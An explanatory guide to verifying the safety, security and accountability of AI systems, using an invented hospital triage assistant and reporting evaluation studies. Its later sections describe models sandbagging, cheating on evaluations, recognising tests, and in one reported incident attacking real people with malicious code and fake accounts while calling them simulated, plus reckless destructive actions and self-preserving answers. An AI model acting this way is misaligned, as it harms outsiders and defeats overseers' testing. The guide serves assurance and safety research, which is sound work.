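# How to verify the safety, security, resilience, interpretability, transparency and accountability of AI systems

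## What AI assurance is and what the six attributes mean

AI assurance is gathering and judging evidence about an AI system, or the organisation behind it, so that other people can have justified confidence in a claim about it. For example, the claim may be that the system rarely causes harm, or that somebody will be held accountable when it does. The practice comes from accounting, where an independent firm examines a company's books because investors cannot do so themselves. Similarly, few buyers and users of AI have the access or knowledge to check a supplier's claims.

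*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), distinguishes between whether people trust a system and whether it deserves their trust. People expose themselves to harm if they trust a system that doesn't deserve it, and they lose the benefits of a trustworthy system if they distrust it. To match people's trust to what a system deserves, an assessor has to examine the system and communicate the findings to people who could not have examined it themselves. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) accordingly describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating, with techniques that range from impact questionnaires to mathematical proof.

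*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, defines assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. Under this definition, the confidence holds only while the system operates within its defined scope. It also has to last through the system's whole life, so someone must renew the evidence when the system or its surroundings change. No system is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable.

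### The five elements of an assessment

In this invented example, a hospital's emergency department buys an assistant that ranks waiting patients by urgency. A nurse enters each patient's age, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen level, and types a few lines of notes. The assistant also uses data from the hospital's record system. It computes an urgency score, converts it to a level from 1 (see at once) to 5 (can safely wait for hours), sorts the waiting list, and displays the reading that weighed most in the score. The nurse can overrule the assistant. One company, the developer, trained the model on past patient records and sells the product, and the hospital runs it.

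Suppose the hospital wants assurance before it switches the assistant on. CDEI, following the accounting profession, says an assurance engagement needs five elements: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion.

The three parties are the responsible party, the practitioner and the assurance user. In the hospital, the developer is the responsible party, an outside assessor is the practitioner, and the medical director, who has to decide whether to rely on the product, is the assurance user. The subject matter must be identifiable and open to consistent evaluation. If the developer changes the software every few months, "the assistant" is too loose a description, but an assessor can examine version 3 as this department uses it for adults.

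Criteria are the benchmarks for the evaluation. The director and the developer might agree that, of the adults who truly belonged in level 1 or 2, the assistant must put fewer than 1 in 200 in level 4 or 5. They would also have to agree on who decides where a patient truly belonged, for instance two senior doctors who read the full record afterwards, because the measured error rate depends on those decisions.

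Evidence must be sufficient, meaning there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning it is relevant and reliable. Forty thousand records from a children's hospital would be plentiful but largely irrelevant. Fifty records from the right department would be far too few to establish a rate below 1 in 200, even though they are relevant.

In the conclusion, the assessor tells the user what assurance the work has produced. Accountants grade the strength of that assurance. A sound conclusion for the hospital would repeat the version, the patients and the criterion, because "the assistant is safe" would cover much more than the assessor had looked at.

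### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, though the everyday word "verify" covers both. Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it is fit for its purpose. *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Batarseh, Freeman and Huang, 2021) quotes a definition from software engineering in which verification determines whether the products of a development phase satisfy the conditions that the developers set at its start. The survey's definition of validation refers to "specified requirements", which makes it hard to tell from verification. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts the clearer wording of the quality standard ISO 9000, in which validation confirms by objective evidence that a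 thing meets the requirements for "a specific intended use or application".

A product can meet its specification and still be unfit for its purpose. Suppose the developer's specification required the assistant to rank patients by their probability of needing a hospital bed overnight. An assessor compares the predictions with what happened and finds them very accurate, so the assistant meets its specification. But a patient with a severe allergic reaction may need an injection within minutes and go home the same evening. The assistant would rank that patient low, as specified. Testing the assistant against its specification could not have revealed this problem, because the specification itself was wrong for the purpose.

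This gap arises easily in machine learning because the developer picks a quantity to predict and a set of past cases instead of writing down the rule by which the model ranks patients. These choices take the place of the specification that a programmer would otherwise have had to spell out.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. In July 2025 NIST outlined a standard for the testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI, with clear definitions as its first aim. A year later, when it published the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST again asked the public how to define and use those four terms.

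### Model, system and organisation

An assessment can examine the model, the system or the organisation. The model is the trained network, which in the hospital turns readings and notes into a score. The system is the whole product around it: the entry form, the thresholds between levels, the screen, the link to the record system and the nurse's power to overrule. The organisation is the company or institution that develops or runs the system, which here means both the developer and the hospital.

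NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines an AI system by its effects, as an engineered or machine-based system whose outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, influence real or virtual environments. Batarseh and colleagues likewise evaluate outcomes at the system level, because that is where the decision or action happens. In the hospital, if the screen has room for only ten names, the eleventh patient may wait unseen, however good the score. Conversely, a nurse who catches the model's mistakes can make the system safer than the model. A result about the model is therefore one piece of evidence about the system, and it is almost no help in judging whether the hospital handles complaints properly.

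### The six attributes

An attribute is a quality that someone claims for an AI system or its developer. NIST's framework defines most of the six covered here. The framework is voluntary, meant for every sector, and now under revision. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026 NIST released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that federal agencies must use in place of "AI" under an executive order of September 2026, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). The draft can still change, so the 2023 definitions remain the settled ones. None of those given here concerns the three subjects listed in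 the Action Plan. NIST has started work on a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water, that uses the characteristics as the framework defines them.

NIST, following an international standard, defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. The conditions matter because an assessor cannot test a safety claim that does not state them.

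Security means that a system keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability through protections against unauthorised access and use. Outsiders cannot read or alter what they should not, or put the system out of action. Threats that NIST cites include adversarial examples (inputs altered to make the model err), the poisoning of training data, and the theft of models.

Resilience is the ability to withstand unexpected adverse events or changes, or to keep functioning through them and degrade "safely and gracefully" when full function is impossible. NIST pairs it with security and counts it as part of security. The two overlap because an attack is one kind of adverse event, but resilience also covers events with other causes, such as a burst water pipe in the server room.

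NIST distinguishes interpretability from explainability more finely than most people do. It uses "explainability" for a representation of the mechanisms by which a system works, which explains how the system reached a decision. It uses "interpretability" for the meaning of the output in light of the system's purpose, which explains why the system reached that decision. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks often call their subject interpretability too, although much of it would count as explainability under NIST's definitions. In the broad sense, which includes both, a system is interpretable to the extent that people can correctly understand how and why it produces its outputs.

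NIST defines transparency by how much information people can get about an AI system and what it produces when they interact with it, knowingly or not. This information may include design decisions, training data, and who decided to deploy the system and when.

Unlike the other attributes, accountability is not defined by NIST, which states that trustworthy AI depends on it and that it presupposes transparency. A workable definition is that an identifiable person or organisation must answer to someone else for what the system does, and faces consequences if the answer is inadequate. The UK government covers this in two of its principles for AI, one on clear lines of accountability and another on the ability of affected people to contest a decision and obtain redress.

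Lists of this kind are usually longer. NIST also includes privacy, fairness, and validity and reliability, and treats the last two as the basis for all the others. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. These additions matter because none of the six attributes, as defined above, would cover the problem if the hospital assistant kept its overall error rate below 1 in 200 but made nearly all its errors on women with heart attacks.

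To test an attribute such as safety, an assessor first has to restate it as a claim precise enough for evidence to support or contradict it. The table gives one such claim per attribute for the hospital assistant, with illustrative numbers.

| Attribute | A claim an assessor could check | What the assessor examines |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Of adults who belonged in level 1 or 2, in the later judgement of two senior doctors, the assistant puts fewer than 1 in 200 in level 4 or 5. | The system in ordinary use |
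| Security | A skilled tester who can write only in the notes field, and has five working days, finds no wording that shifts a patient by two levels without changing the medical facts. | The system under attack |
| Resilience | If the link to the record system fails, the assistant warns the nurses within one minute and shows the list in the order they set by hand. Once the link returns, full ranking resumes within 30 minutes with no patient missing. | The system during and after a fault |
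| Interpretability | In at least 95 of 100 cases, the reading that the assistant displays as its main reason is the one whose replacement by a normal value lowers the score most. | The model and the reasons on the screen |
| Transparency | The developer's documentation for the hospital gives the sources and years of the training records, the error rates by age group and every change of version, and all of it matches the developer's internal records. | Documents and the facts behind them |
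| Accountability | For every ranking in the past year the hospital can name the person who had authority to overrule it, and every patient who complains receives an answer within 30 days from an officer with power to put things right. | The hospital and the people in it |

### Why evidence for one attribute says little about another

The safety claim is about how often the assistant makes a dangerous mistake among the patients who actually arrive. The security claim is about cases an attacker chooses, however rare they are among ordinary patients. Suppose one odd phrase in the notes sends any patient to the top of the list. Forty thousand ordinary records may never contain that phrase. The assistant would then meet the safety claim comfortably but fail the security claim as soon as somebody found the phrase. Resilience also involves time, because the assistant has to recover after a failure.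 A trial in which the connection never dropped gives no evidence about how well it recovers from a lost connection.

Whether a system is interpretable depends on who is trying to understand it as well as on the system itself. An assistant that ranked everyone by age alone, and displayed age as its reason, would be easy to understand but dangerous to use. Transparency concerns the information people receive about a system, and that information can accurately describe a poor product. NIST notes that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, secure or fair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is. Disclosure makes the other attributes easier to check, but is not evidence that the system has them.

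Of the six attributes, accountability depends least on the software, because it is a relation between people. If two hospitals ran identical copies of the assistant, testing it would not show that a doctor reviews every complaint at one hospital and nobody reads them at the other.

A single weakness can involve several attributes, so an assessor who checks each attribute separately can miss it. Kapusta and colleagues give the example of a robot. Security testers look for familiar weaknesses in the surrounding software, and a safety board confirms that the mechanical parts meet their reliability figures. Both teams pass the robot, but neither has checked whether a doctored sensor input could make it move dangerously. The odd phrase in the hospital notes is a similar flaw, a security weakness that harms sicker patients by making them wait longer.

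## Safety: showing that harm is rare enough

A system is safe when its risk of causing harm in a stated setting is low enough to accept. Risk combines how often a harm happens with how bad it is, so a checkable safety claim specifies the harm, the setting and a maximum rate. One example is the hospital's claim that fewer than 1 in 200 urgent adults end up in level 4 or 5. Safety is difficult to verify for the worst harms because people accept them only at very low rates, which leaves an assessor with few or no cases to count.

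Reliability differs from safety because a system can do harm reliably. The assistant that ranked patients by their chance of needing a bed overnight would pass any reliability test but wrongly rank every patient with a severe allergic reaction. An assistant that crashes twice a day is unreliable, but it may still be safe if the nurses notice at once and rank patients by hand. A safety assessment therefore has to identify the possible harm first, then examine how the system could cause it.

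### Hazard analysis

In a hazard analysis, engineers and people who know the setting work out how a system could cause harm, ideally before anyone builds or tests it. Older methods mainly cover failures of individual parts. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas explain in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. STPA suits machine learning because a model can produce a harmful output while running normally.

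The analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes that nobody is willing to accept. For the hospital, one loss is that a patient dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment came too late. The analysts then name hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. One hazard is that a patient who needs care within minutes is in the waiting room and no clinician knows it. A doctor may still happen to walk past in time, but the hospital can control who knows about its patients more readily than how fast an illness progresses, which it can't control at all. The analysts turn each hazard into a constraint that rules it out. In this case, a clinician must learn of every such patient within, say, five minutes of arrival.

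Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what directs whom and what information comes back. The assistant sorts the list, the nurse decides whom to call, managers set staffing levels, and the developer sends updates. Readings, complaints and incident reports come back as feedback. For each control action, the analysts look for four kinds of unsafe action. The table shows these for one control action, the assistant's assignment of an urgency level.

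| Kind of unsafe action | Example in the emergency department | Constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The action is missing | The oxygen reading is blank, so the assistant assigns no level and leaves the patient off the list. | A patient without a level appears at the top, marked for the nurse. |
| The action itself causes the hazard | The assistant puts a patient with a heart attack in level 5. | A patient with chest pain stays in level 1 or 2 until a nurse has looked. |
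| The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse enters a dangerously low blood pressure, and the level changes 20 minutes later. | New readings change the list within ten seconds. |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The assistant keeps a patient in level 4 for three hours on the readings from arrival. | A level expires after 30 minutes, and the nurse measures again. |

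Finally, the analysts look for causes. The assistant might put a patient with a heart attack in level 5 because its training records contain the mistakes of doctors who missed heart attacks in similar patients. A nurse might have typed the pulse into the wrong field. Or the nurse, who could have overruled the ranking, may have stopped checking rankings after months of sensible ones. An assessor who tested only the model would miss that last cause.

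Some of the resulting constraints are easy to verify. For example, an engineer can leave a reading blank and see where the patient appears. Others, such as the one on wrongly low levels, require counting errors over many patients. The method's main weakness is that it covers only the hazards somebody thought of, and no calculation shows how many they missed. This problem is worse for a general-purpose language model, because nobody can list all its uses in advance. Developers of these models therefore focus much of their testing on a few severe harms.

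### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability test measures what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a simulated company network. A propensity test measures what the model tends to do when it has an opportunity to misbehave. In November 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute called measuring propensity "a significantly harder scientific problem". An attempted break-in has a clear outcome, but whether a model misbehaves depends on the circumstances, and the assessor has to guess which ones matter.

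If a model cannot carry out an attack even with expert help and plenty of time, that is good evidence that it won't carry one out, whatever its tendencies. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the assessors tried to get the model to succeed. In 2026 UK AISI showed that raising the limit on the computing power an agent may use changes its measured capability. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluations can overstate capability too. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that finds a shortcut to the answer hasn't shown the skill. When a model succeeds without cheating, the result shows that the harm is possible but not how often it would happen.

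A single bad act in a propensity test shows that the model will behave that way under those conditions, but a test with no bad acts only puts an upper limit on how often it does so under the same conditions. The assessor also has to notice any bad acts. In a 2026 test, UK AISI examined runs in which models continued sabotage already present in their earlier history. In 65% of such runs, the model Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage while presenting its work as harmless, compared with 5–8% for two older models. An assessor who read only the finished work could have missed the sabotage.

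Developers publish results of both kinds in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of its earlier Opus 4.8 and better than that of other developers' models. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals.

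Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines the two kinds of evidence into one argument, an approach that later sections cover under assurance cases. It claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also makes claims about propensity, for instance that expected harm from known misalignment (a tendency to act against what developers and users intend) is low. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

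### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an assessor runs n trials and sees no failures. If each trial fails with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a completely clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5% of the time, and in that sense the assessor has 95% confidence that the rate is lower. The true rate may be far below this upper limit, or zero.

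To show that the serious error rate is below 1 in 200, the hospital needs to test the assistant on about 600 urgent adults and find no serious errors. With only 50 error-free records, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 17. If the assistant makes one serious error, the 3 in the formula becomes roughly 4.7, and the hospital needs about 950 urgent adults. If one arrival in five is urgent, finding that many takes nearly 5,000 arrivals.

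A product with many users can do a lot of harm even after a long run of trials without a failure. After 10,000 such trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is 300 failures a day at a million uses a day. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure.

These figures also depend on assumptions that real tests often break. One is that the trials are independent. Suppose the 10,000 trials consist of 100 scenarios, each reworded 100 times. If rewording makes no difference to whether the model fails, the assessor has in effect run only 100 trials, and the limit is 3%, or 30,000 failures a day. The right limit probably lies between the two figures, but the assessor can't tell where from a test with no failures, because it takes failures to show whether they cluster.

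The trials must also resemble real use. The illnesses the assistant handles may differ in winter, and the developer may change the software after the test. Similarly, if the developer fixes every failure and repeats the same trials until they all pass, the final run shows that the fixes work on those cases but provides little evidence about new ones.

Finally, graders can miss failures. If they catch only a share d of them, the limit rises to 3/(n × d). If they catch half, 10,000 trials with no recorded failures are still consistent with up to 600 failures a day.

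### Driverless miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which is how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. This looked impractical at the time, since 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed more than 12 years. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

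Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It reported that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, Fortune, November 2026).

The record is good evidence for the claim about injuries in the places and on the roads where Waymo has operated. Crashes that injure people are dozens of times more common than fatal ones, so a fleet has enough of them over this distance to measure their rate directly. The main uncertainty is in the comparison with human drivers, because Waymo did the analysis and someone has to decide which drivers are comparable.

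Waymo's cars may well also kill fewer people than human drivers do, but the record does not yet establish this. Kalra and Paddock's figure requires a record without deaths, and there has been at least one. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate counts every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death in 270 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate is about 1.8 per 100 million miles, well above the human figure of 1.09. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a one-in-five chance of no more than one death over this distance.

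The total mileage is also weak evidence about safety in unusual conditions. In November 2026 California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them entered a construction closure. Millions of uneventful miles on city streets are poor evidence of how the cars will handle a closed freeway. The total also combines miles driven over several years by different software versions, so a claim about the newest version rests partly on the record of earlier ones.

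### Forecasting rare behaviour

Under the rule of three, every clean trial counts the same, even if it was a near miss. With a language model, an assessor can measure how close a trial came to failure. The model's answers vary between attempts, so a request that it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth try. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, and uses these probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet appeared.

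Their method uses the most dangerous requests to project a trend. Among 1,000 requests, the assessor finds the probability exceeded by only the top 1 in 100, then the probability exceeded by only the top 1 in 1,000, and extends the trend from there. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests the trend's shape. The assessor converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). If the extreme scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard patterns for extremes, the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Jones and colleagues fitted that line to the ten highest scores in the test.

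For example, suppose the top 1 in 100 requests succeed at least once in a million tries, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least once in 10,000. Extending the line through these invented figures gives about 1 success in 460 tries for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. The assessor would then have good reason to expect some failures after release, despite having seen none so far.

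Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude models with 100,000 requests for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some misses were much larger, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the most dangerous ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method, and underestimates are the worse mistake for safety.

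The researchers also tested whether system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, could lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average. They acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what a model does when it works freely.

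The method assumes that requests after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks this assumption. The method also assumes that the ten highest scores already lie on the straight part of the line. A different sample of requests can change those scores, and therefore the forecast. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test sample, but popular models receive billions, and nobody has checked the method at that scale. A rising line therefore gives a developer a reason to fix something before release, but a flat line is weaker evidence that the model is safe, because the sample may have missed the dangerous requests.

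### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A language model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean record understates the risk. A model that treats the test as a simulation may also do things it would not do to real people, in which case the test overstates the risk.

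Models now often recognise that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, for which Anthropic inspected the model's internal activity during automated behaviour tests. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the measured rate of bad behaviour for the effect of awareness.

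An incident in July 2026 combined the two errors. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute was testing the hacking skills of several models, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026), the institute reviewed 122 runs and found that models had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of them. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and the institute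 found no real-world harm.

During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated characters in the exercise. One innocent explanation is that the model would have stopped if it had recognised them as real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the attack with simulated tools. They cut off the record just before the model submitted the malicious code. They then edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on in long tasks, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They let the model continue in some replays and questioned it in others.

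With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The innocent explanation therefore fails for Mythos 5. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid reason that the researchers found favoured a simulation, which was the conclusion that allowed the model to continue its task.

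Anthropic's replays seem to conflict with this, but the difference is probably one of timing. Bot Mutiny reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was well under way, the model stopped in 2% of replays, and in 5% when edits made clear that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that a kind of momentum builds up. If so, a propensity test made of short tasks could miss behaviour that appears only late in a long task.

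Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to measure how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four in at most 1%. Anthropic's system card had rated Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 roughly level on overall behaviour, so a broad assessment can miss a large difference in one setting. The gap between these two models may be smaller than it looks, because Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

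Opus 5.5 made no such attempt in 300 runs. By the rule of three, its rate in these challenges is below 1%, or below 3% if the three runs of each challenge count as one trial. But the newer Anthropic models wrote that the challenge might be a test of their alignment far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. Either explanation would lead to fewer attacks, so attack rates alone can't distinguish them, and researchers would need to compare the same model with and without awareness that it is being tested.

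One response to this problem is to treat good and bad results differently. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that its surroundings are simulated. Models have also written that real people were simulated, and OpenAI found signs of such reasoning in 0.76% of its internal traffic from real work. The advice makes failures more informative, but it doesn't restore confidence in a clean result from a model that recognised the test. It is also harder to apply to GPT-6 Astra, which correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its behaviour with real tools might differ.

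Developers can also search records of their models' past work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from training, evaluations and other internal work. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, in which its models had gained access to outsiders' systems, and no others as severe. Such a search covers far more behaviour than a staged test can, but its value depends on the share of failures it catches. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four incidents because it left out some of the relevant transcripts. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Anthropic's routine monitoring would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look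 justified.

A third reply is to rely less on the model's behaviour. UK AISI now argues that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, and it has committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls. In hazard analysis, this is a constraint on the system around the model, and engineers can check it without knowing how the model tends to behave. Anthropic likewise says that the safeguards on its public product Fable 5 would have flagged the attack immediately if they had been on. But many customers want agents that can use the internet and write to other people's systems. Developers can't completely block that access in those products, so safety still depends partly on how the model tends to behave.

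## Security: testing against an attacker

A system is secure when an attacker with stated resources can't make it misbehave, tamper with it or steal from it. Because the attacker chooses the input, security depends on how the system handles the worst input the attacker can find, not on its average performance on ordinary inputs.

Suppose the hospital's assistant fails on one input in a million by sending the patient to the top of the list regardless of illness. A department with 100,000 arrivals a year would meet such an input by accident about once in ten years, and a test on 40,000 ordinary records has only a 4% chance of including one. But an attacker with a copy of the assistant, trying ten random inputs a second, would find one in a little over a day on average, and could then use it to trigger the failure every time. A skilled attacker would find one faster than random search.

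Security testers therefore try to find out whether any input the attacker can supply causes a failure, and how much effort it takes to find such an input. A checkable claim has to state both which inputs the attacker can supply and the amount of effort, as the hospital's claim does by specifying the notes field and five working days.

### Deciding which attackers matter

Attackers can target the model's behaviour, its training data, or its stored weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and the infrastructure around them. An attack on behaviour gives the model harmful inputs without changing it. An attack on training data changes what the model learns, perhaps long before the hospital buys it. Attackers who get into the infrastructure may copy or alter the weights, or take patient records without touching the model.

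Threat modelling is the work of deciding which of these attacks to prepare for. The analysts list what is worth protecting, who might attack it, what those people want, and what they can reach. Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, offer a vocabulary for this step, sorting attacks by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their taxonomy is a draft for NIST, which set 18 December 2026 as the deadline for comments. This edition concentrates on agents, according to NIST. For the hospital, three entries might look like this:

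| Attacker | Goal | What the attacker can reach | Evidence the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient who wants to be seen sooner | A higher place on the list | The wording of the nurse's notes | A test of the notes field by people trying to cheat it |
| A dishonest employee at a firm that supplies training records | Wrong levels for certain patients | The records, before training | A history of where the records came from and who could change them |
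| A criminal group | Patient records to hold for ransom | Anything connected to the internet, including suppliers' software | An attempted break-in at the hospital and the developer |

The output is a list of attacks to test for and a decision about which others to leave untested. As with hazard analysis, the list contains only the attacks somebody thought of. It also goes out of date, because a new connection to another system gives attackers something new to reach.

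### What a failed attack proves

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into computers and networks with the owner's permission. The owner sets the scope and duration, and sometimes provides inside information. The specialists then report each weakness they found, the steps that exposed it and its severity. Red teaming of an AI model usually targets the model's behaviour instead. The testers receive a goal, a level of access and a limit on hours or attempts. They report the share of attempts that succeeded, or the effort they needed before the first success.

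An attack's success rate and the effort needed for a first success can give very different impressions of a system's security. If an attack works in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 100 of them has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. One success may be enough to steal a file, so effort to first success is usually the more useful measure. The success rate matters more when each attempt takes a lot of resources or is likely to raise an alarm.

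A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they report. The company sets the rules and payments, and it receives reports from people with a wider range of skills than one firm could hire. But it doesn't know how many people looked, or for how long. If few reports arrive, the system may be strong, the pay may be too low, or someone may have found a flaw and sold it elsewhere.

Even a successful bounty may produce little evidence that outsiders can use. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that all three companies paid for flaws found in AI agents, but none published an advisory or listed the flaws in the public catalogue of known flaws. Customers on older versions might therefore never learn that they were exposed, and an assessor searching the catalogue for these flaws would find no record of them.

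When testers find nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they tried. If a red team works for 200 hours without success, and successes arrive at a constant rate, the rule of three puts the upper limit on that rate at 3 in 200 hours. At that limit, an equally skilled attacker who spent another 200 hours would have a 95% chance of getting in. The result still gives useful assurance against a patient who might spend an evening on the problem, but almost none against a criminal group with a year to spend. A report of "nothing found" should therefore state who tried, for how long, with what access and with which tools.

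Defences that passed fixed tests have often failed against attackers who adapted to them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that defences based on better prompts or extra training remain vulnerable to such attackers. Testers should therefore know how a defence works and have time to change their approach after each failure. Rerunning old attacks is a good way to check that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness, but it gives little evidence of how well the system would resist new attacks.

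### A guarantee against small changes

Testing can find an input that makes a system fail, but it can't show that no such input exists. For some classifiers, a mathematical proof can do so within limits. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a tight guarantee for one method, randomised smoothing. The method treats an input as a list of numbers, makes many copies of the list, and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label becomes the answer.

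If the winning label has probability p, and p is above one half, then no change to the input smaller than R can alter the answer:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share back into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the straight-line distance between the old and new inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each input value.

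The formula holds because the noisy copies form a cloud around the input. If an attacker moves the input by a distance d, the cloud moves by d/σ standard deviations but still overlaps its old position, which limits how many votes the winning label can lose. In the worst case, the label's probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. Suppose a version of the hospital's assistant uses only numerical readings, scaled so that one unit of pulse is 10 beats a minute. For a patient with these values, an attacker who falsified only the pulse reading, by up to 11 beats a minute, could not change the urgency level. This holds however skilled the attacker is, because the proof covers every change of that size.

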